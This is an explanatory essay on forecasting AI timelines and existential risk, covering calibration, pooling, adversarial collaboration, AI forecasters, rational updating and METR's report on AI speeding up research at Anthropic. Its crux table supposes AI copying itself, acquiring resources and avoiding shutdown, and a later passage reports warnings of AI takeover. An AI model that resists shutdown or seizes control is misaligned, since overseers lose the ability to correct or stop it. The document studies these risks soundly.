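A forecaster can test a chain by imagining, at each step, that all the earlier steps have happened. This can raise or lower the step's probability. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that humans lose all power, comes after AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. That damage would show that the systems were dangerous and hard to control, which makes the loss of power more likely, but it would also frighten governments into acting, which makes it less likely. A forecaster who gives the same probability with and without the damage has probably not taken it into account.

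An estimate of all existential risk from AI also has to include the other routes. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out people using AI to make a biological weapon, and a takeover after 2070. If another route has a 4% chance and the two can't both happen, the combined chance is 9%.

Finally, the forecaster can build a separate chain for the opposite outcome. If the chain for catastrophe gives 5% and the chain for avoiding it gives 41%, the two add up to only 46%, although one of the outcomes must happen. The forecaster then has to look for routes to either outcome that the chains left out, and for steps whose probabilities are too low, until the two answers add up to 100%.

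## Challenging an estimate and combining it with others

Forecasters can improve a first estimate by looking for mistakes in their reasoning and by combining it with other people's estimates. Researchers have measured how well these methods work on political and economic questions that are settled within a year or so. There is much less evidence for questions about advanced AI, and some of the methods don't correct errors that most forecasters share, such as expecting AI progress to come later than it does.

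### Training in calibration

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, its volunteers forecast hundreds of events that intelligence analysts worry about, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The project randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% better than a control group's, a modest gain but a worthwhile one for so little training. If the control group had averaged 0.20, the trained group would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188.

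Training of this kind mainly reduces overconfidence, but it also seems to have made people better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved this ability, called resolution, as well as calibration. Moving all their probabilities towards 50% could make people less overconfident, but it would not improve their resolution.

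It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The tournament questions typically had answers within 12 months. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which experts still beat simple base rates 25 years ahead on some questions, but were much less accurate than they had been over two years. Superforecasters, many of whom earned the title in these tournaments, still badly underestimated AI progress as a group in 2022. People can learn how far to trust their knowledge of politics by practising on elections and border disputes, but they can't learn from this how fast language models will improve.

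### Reasons against, and several dates

Chang and colleagues left it to later research to determine which of the training module's several parts helped. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, such training commonly includes deliberately searching for information that contradicts one's own belief. This targets confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports one's existing view.

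A forecaster can challenge an estimate by imagining that the date has passed and the forecast was wrong, and writing down the most likely explanations. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance by 2035. They imagine 2036 without it, and think of two explanations: a shortage of electricity, and models that do well on tests but can't run a long project. If they think each has a 10% chance of delaying AGI past 2035, and the two are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 19%, so 90% was too high. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2035 should instead imagine that it arrived by then, and explain how. Either forecaster can overcorrect, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

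Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasting programs, or bots, to describe one scenario that ends in "no" and another that ends in "yes" before answering a question. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most questions, though not for AI test scores. All of Metaculus's own bots get the same instructions, so their results don't show whether either piece of advice helps.

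Giving probabilities for several dates reveals a different kind of mistake. Suppose a forecaster who names 2035 for AGI then gives probabilities of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 55% by 2045. These figures imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it has a 44% chance of arriving in the next five years, but if it hasn't arrived by 2035, it has only a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten. The forecaster might have a reason for this, such as expecting investors to give up after 2035, but more likely they never thought about what happens after the date they named.

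The evidence for using several dates is indirect. Researchers' forecasts moved by 17 years when Grace and colleagues gave them years and asked for probabilities, instead of giving them probabilities and asking for years, so an answer to only one form of the question is unreliable. Answering both forms shows people where their answers conflict, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A probability for a date two years away also lets others start scoring the forecast sooner.

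### Pooling 1% and 20%

There is more direct evidence for pooling. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast had an advantage of about one standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, that is the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute found that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

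The median of two forecasts is just their average, so with few forecasters the choice is usually between averaging the probabilities and averaging the odds. Suppose that one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. The simple average is 10.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is

√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050,

which is a probability of about 4.8%.

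The simple average is correct if one of the two forecasters has the right probability and nobody can tell which. The risk then has an even chance of being 1% or 20%, which averages to 10.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are looking at the same evidence and misjudging its strength at random. If one forecaster's odds are twice what they should be and the other's are half, the errors cancel.

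The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same answer whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Tripling the odds raises 1% to 2.9% and 20% to 42.9%, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 13.1%. Tripling the odds of the earlier pooled estimate, 4.8%, also gives 13.1%. With simple averages, updating first gives 22.9% and pooling first gives 26.0%.

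A single tiny probability can dominate the geometric mean of odds. In the institute's 2023 study of AI risk, the final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%. The simple average of those two is 27.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.1%. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.01% instead, the result would have been about 1.1%, although hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A forecast of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other forecasters thought.

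There are no outcomes for catastrophes against which to test the rules for combining estimates, so it is best to report both results. If a decision depends on which result is used, it should be treated as depending on an unresolved disagreement. The choice of participants can matter just as much. The 2023 study had 11 skeptical and 11 concerned participants, and their final estimates had a mean of about 12% and a median of 2.2%. That median is halfway between the estimates of the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group, so it reflects the decision to recruit equal numbers.

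### Why pooling can't remove a shared error

Suppose that everyone forecasting an AI test score makes the same error b, and each person also makes a separate random error with standard deviation s. If n people average their forecasts, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/n.

Averaging more forecasts reduces the random error but not the error that all the forecasters share. If the shared error is 20 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 15, one forecaster will typically be wrong by 25 points, the average of ten forecasts by 20.6, and the average of a thousand by 20.0.

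The average, the median and the geometric mean also fall between the lowest and highest forecasts. When experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, combining the two figures in any of these ways would have given at most 8.6%. This may partly explain why the tournament's median, despite its advantage over individuals, did not beat a simple extension of the trend. Forecasters who want to reduce a shared error need to add forecasts that don't share it, such as one based on that trend or ones from people with different training and sources.

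Adding more forecasters can also make a pool worse. Metaculus combined the forecasts of its best-performing bots and compared them with those of professional human forecasters. The top bot alone scored about 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below. Larger teams clearly did worse, because they had to include weaker bots. The differences among the small teams could easily be luck.

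### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

A person can also test an estimate by arguing with someone who strongly disagrees. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute organised its 2023 study of AI risk this way after experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to persuade each other about extinction.

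Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates.

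The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might change people's minds, and collected forecasts on the most promising. The table gives some of the median answers. The skeptics initially put the risk at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%.

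| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
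| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

These medians are rough. The concerned group's estimate of 17% after two deadly incidents is lower than its starting estimate, perhaps because participants expected such incidents to frighten governments into acting. But when participants had only about ten minutes for a similar question, the median was 37%.

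The answers to some popular questions would not have changed the median estimate in either group, including whether US economic growth averages at least 4% a year and whether the government requires companies to test AI models before release. Even the first event in the table, one of the best cruxes, was expected to reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

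This is partly because a forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic who puts the probability at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. In general, if a forecaster is nearly certain, no event they consider likely can change their estimate much.

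Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out one that the group itself had listed, that survival requires many things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares have the same disagreement about which outcome to divide into steps.

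The groups also began from different base rates. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the many animals that died out after humans arrived. They trusted different people too, and each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

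Another reader thought the concerned group's failure to shift the views of smart people with excellent forecasting records was a very bad sign for its arguments. This failure would be stronger evidence if those records had included success at forecasting AI. It is also fairly normal for views not to change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among researchers asked about their own collaborations, about 34% described a change of belief, 24% described none and about 41% said it was complicated.

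A smaller study helps show where the disagreement lies. In 2025 METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would progress as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The gap nearly closed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when both groups had to assume that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects.

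But the groups still disagreed about what would follow. The experts gave a chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters put every one below 0.5%. Even telling them to assume a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. With so few participants, this only suggests that shared evidence about AI's abilities can settle disagreements about how fast AI will progress much more easily than disagreements about how it will affect society.

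### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 a person could get a second opinion from an AI forecaster, which is usually a general model like Claude or ChatGPT running inside software that guides its research. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, for $8. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

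ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in mid-2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

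Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Those superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although the Good Judgment Project's trials found that teams do better. Some AI systems may also be copying the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

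The company has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old human forecasts is fair, and the institute made the same point. The company's counterexample is weaker. Before the US central bank cut interest rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, so this one success is little evidence of who forecasts better.

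Metaculus avoided several of these problems in a tournament from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions at the same time, and the bots could not see the humans' forecasts. The bot team finished 1.25 points behind the professionals, compared with 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The 1.25-point gap could easily have been luck, though nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

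AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions, which matter most for planning. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI much worse at these questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on them. Every crux in the 2023 study is a conditional question. Conditional forecasts also don't show causation, since a bad economy could both help a party win and lead to a crash.

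There is even less evidence about distant or unusual events. Two AI forecasters gave Alexander estimates of 1% and 2.2% for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. That may be true, but Alexander more or less admits that someone trying to avoid an unwelcome answer would say the same thing.

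AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months. Some experts think misses like this don't show a problem with the methods. But many AI forecasters run on the same few models and read the same news, so agreement among five of them may be little more evidence than a single forecast. Combining their forecasts with human ones won't correct an error that both make.

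### Which method for which bias

Scattered error is noise, not bias, but it is in the table because pooling is often mistaken for a remedy for both.

| Problem | Sign that it is present | Method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Events given 90% happen much less often than that | Calibration training | Strong for political questions about a year ahead; little for distant AI questions |
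| Confirmation bias | The forecaster can't describe a likely way to be wrong | Writing down reasons for the opposite answer | Moderate: often part of training that works, but the trials didn't test it separately |
| Fixing on one date | Probabilities for other years don't fit the date given | Giving probabilities for several dates | Weak: it exposes conflicts, but may not improve accuracy |
| Scattered error | People with the same information give very different answers | Pooling | Strong for short-range questions |
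| Shared error | Most forecasts miss on the same side | Adding trends and forecasters with different backgrounds | Limited: in 2022 the pooled forecast did not beat the trend |
| Distrust between camps | Each side believes only its own experts | Adversarial collaboration | Weak for closing the gap, better for finding its causes |

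## Updating a forecast as evidence arrives

Even a well-argued estimate needs revising when a company releases a better model or someone publishes a surprising measurement. Forecasters can overreact to each piece of news, or underreact until the evidence is overwhelming. Others can check for both mistakes before the outcome is known, because a rational person's revisions have to balance in a particular way.

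### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Every forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they may give later, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule kept the skeptics in the 2023 study of AI risk from expecting to change their forecasts much. Someone who says 20% but expects next month's news to raise this to 30% on average already has a reason to say 30%.

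People often take this to mean that nobody can rationally predict the direction of their next change of mind. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains why that is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should expect to become surer. They have a 99% chance of going up by one point and a 1% chance of going down by 99, and

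0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

Forecast dates for AGI often move predictably later with each year that passes without AGI, and this is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already arrived. The average wait is ten years. After a year without AGI, the average wait is still ten years, so the expected date is a year later than before. This one-year delay had a 90% chance of happening, and it was balanced by a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in the first year, nine years ahead of the average.

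The rule also means that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double. Carlsmith applies the rule to people who dismiss AI risk until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would put the risk at 1% if it did, their estimate today should be at least 0.1%.

### Predictable updating

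Many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. This made sense for those who hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. But others became more worried even though they had expected a model about that good. Carlsmith thinks this will keep happening with later models unless people take the progress they expect into account now.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

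0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42.

Without such a model in front of them, though, they may say 10%. Carlsmith attributes this to distant events feeling abstract, even to people who believe in them. He admits to the same mistake in his 2021 report, which put the chance of dangerous AI systems existing by 2070 at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Those figures imply that if the systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be all right. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be more frightened than his figures implied.

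The rule shows that two estimates conflict, but not which one is wrong. People who are afraid of flying may think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise the estimate they make at home to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future judgement more because he will know more by then, but he accepts that this varies by case.

Forecasts of AI progress can go wrong in the same way. Someone may expect time horizons to double every four months, then move their AGI date earlier each time a new model matches that trend. Each such result makes the trend slightly more credible, but most of the move counts the same evidence twice.

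### A test for overreaction

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test of a forecaster's past probabilities. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If an estimate goes from p to q, the difference between the two is

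(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

This averages zero, because the average value of q is p. Put simply, people should change their minds only as much as they learn.

Suppose a forecaster's probability for an AI milestone goes from 50% to 20% and then to 70%. The movement is

(0.2 − 0.5)² + (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34,

while uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, a drop of 0.04. The forecaster has moved a lot and is almost as unsure as before, which is a sign of overreaction. A forecaster who becomes very sure with hardly any movement may have the opposite problem, such as ignoring evidence against an early opinion.

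But one such series doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational. A rational forecaster at 50% can have up to a 62.5% chance of falling to 20%, and from there up to a 29% chance of rising to 70%, so a rational forecaster could produce this series as often as 18% of the time. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above 2.69 by the time the answer is known would reject rationality with 95% confidence. They believe the true cutoff is about 1.31, which is nearly four times the movement in this example. Moves that start from exactly 50% never count as excessive on this test, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

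The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to almost 600,000 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this result. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half.

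People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. Participants treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and began to underreact once the evidence was more than about 1.8 times as likely if a claim was true as if it was false. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to each week's test scores and underreact to the rare finding that should change their minds.

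The test needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2030. It doesn't work on a series of expected dates, because a three-year change is large for someone who was confident of 2029 and small for someone whose estimates range to 2100.

### How the *AI 2027* forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published changes to its forecasts in unusual detail. *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. 2027 was the authors' most likely year, not their median. They moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026.

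The table shows the dates by which two of the authors thought there was a 50% chance that an "automated coder" would exist. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
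| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. In its simplest form, this "pace multiplier" is the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change actually took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, while OpenAI took about six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

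The group averaged the multipliers within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the estimate by ten or twenty points. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at 70–90%.

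The group converted the multiplier of 0.65 into dates by dividing the scenario's time spans by it. The scenario had the rapid advance starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group then added several months because it expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

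This calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario's course at a constant fraction of its speed. It is also sensitive to revised starting figures. For example, AI's contribution to the speed of software research came out behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025.

In June 2025, titotal had criticised the model behind the original dates. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. The total time then stays below ten times the length of the first doubling, however many doublings are needed. If the first takes five months, 20 doublings take 44 months and 30 take 48, so starting with a time horizon a thousand times shorter delays reaching the goal by only four months. titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve, although its shape largely determined the answer.

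The criticism was strong, and the group has since conceded part of it. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should curve upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. Actual time horizons had grown 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as a typical curve from the model itself.

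### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

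The estimate rests mainly on an index of test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors.

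Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the report to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get this figure is to attribute 80% of the extra speed to AI:

1 + 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 1.7.

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. Kokotajlo had then thought there was a 50% chance that, before 2029, there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Now all the authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

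A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is a good reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in that model and 20% confident in a faster one, under which the same result had a 40% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be about 71% confident in the faster model. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall rate was only 1.3 times the old one. AI's contribution would then be about 1.24 times, which is much less surprising, so anyone who treats 1.7 as a known fact will update too far.

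The forecasters turned the new figure into a date in several ways. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched it, the median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date became later when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods draw on the same few measurements at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

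### Did people move too far?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, considers it the most important AI risk news of the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If training computing power hasn't started growing faster, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is around ten times,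 close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. If such gains keep compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. He doubts that its staff would agree.

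When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures understate AI's total effect because the baseline, GPT-5.2, was already useful. But METR's estimate also measures acceleration since late 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, so the two estimates are roughly comparable. The main weakness is that the answers come from a different company.

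Tadepalli also points out that METR did not rule out growth in the computing power available for experiments. A company has reason to give its researchers more of it as they become more productive. One model implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's main estimate of 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Dividing the estimate that includes other companies' models, 1.4, leaves about 1.1, which is close to the figure from OpenAI's survey. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which of METR's estimates is more accurate, and the redactions make that hard for outsiders to judge.

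He notes that METR's evidence is about AI research and doesn't show whether AI that excels at research would soon master every other kind of intellectual work. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast for white-collar work, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. He also thinks Google DeepMind could not have caught up with its rivals' public models so quickly if better internal AI were now decisive. This argument is weaker, because he accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

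Tadepalli finds people's reactions suspiciously lopsided. This complaint has some force, because forecasters should not expect new evidence to move their forecasts in a particular direction on average. Anyone who brought their forecast forward by years when METR reported a doubling should have been prepared to push it back if METR had found no acceleration.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he thinks many of them should have updated their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described faster progress. Further evidence came in July, when Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that AI had more than doubled the effective output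 of Anthropic's researchers, although some of his colleagues disagreed.

Mowshowitz's position fits the public evidence best. Even on Tadepalli's reading, AI is speeding up its own development somewhat, so forecasters who assumed no such effect should move their dates earlier. But a forecast that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 depends heavily on AI having caused most of the acceleration, and METR's reasons for believing that are largely secret.

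### Preparing for the next surprise

A forecaster can guard against overreaction by writing down how much each possible result would change their estimate. Suppose that someone in October 2026 gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 a 20% chance and knew that METR was about to report. They could have filled in a table like this one:

| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | Chance of this result | Forecast afterwards |
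|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3 times the old rate | 50% | 10% |
| 1.3 to 1.6 times | 30% | 20% |
| Above 1.6 times | 20% | 45% |

The weighted average of the last column is 20%, which matches today's forecast, so the plan is consistent. If the forecaster would forecast 70% after the highest result, the average rises to 25%, and either today's forecast or one of the other entries has to change. Filling in the table in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

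Keeping old forecasts public lets other people check for repeated moves in one direction and for too much movement back and forth. Probabilities for a fixed event and year are more useful for this than a median date. But a public record can also make people reluctant to admit a mistake. Carlsmith advises people to "just say 'oops'" when an old estimate was badly wrong, instead of moving slowly towards the right answer to look consistent.

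Forecasters should also separate new evidence from changes to the model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder about 18 months earlier. The reasons he and his colleagues listed included new time-horizon measurements and a faster estimated doubling time. But he had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change. Running the old model on the new data before changing any assumptions would show readers how much of a revision comes from measurements and how much from the forecaster's impressions.

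## Forecasting whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly

After METR's report on Anthropic, some researchers warned about what AI will do, as well as how soon it will be able to do it. One was Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

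A forecast of whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly is harder to check along the way than a forecast of how fast AI will progress. A speed forecast for 2032 can start to look wrong in 2027, because new test results come out every few weeks. But someone who expects superintelligence to overpower humanity and someone who expects it to serve humanity can both predict that next year's models will be helpful most of the time, so another year of helpful models does little to settle the argument. Both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration looked hard for events that would settle it, but even the best events they found would barely have narrowed the gap between their forecasts.

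People also have to agree on what a good outcome is, because they can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether the future will be good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median LEAP expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. The experts also expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. But they expect average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to barely change however fast AI improves.

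### Estimates of catastrophe by 2100

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dying within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans surviving). The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last two rows are also from the tournament, but the experts in them are AI specialists.

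| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

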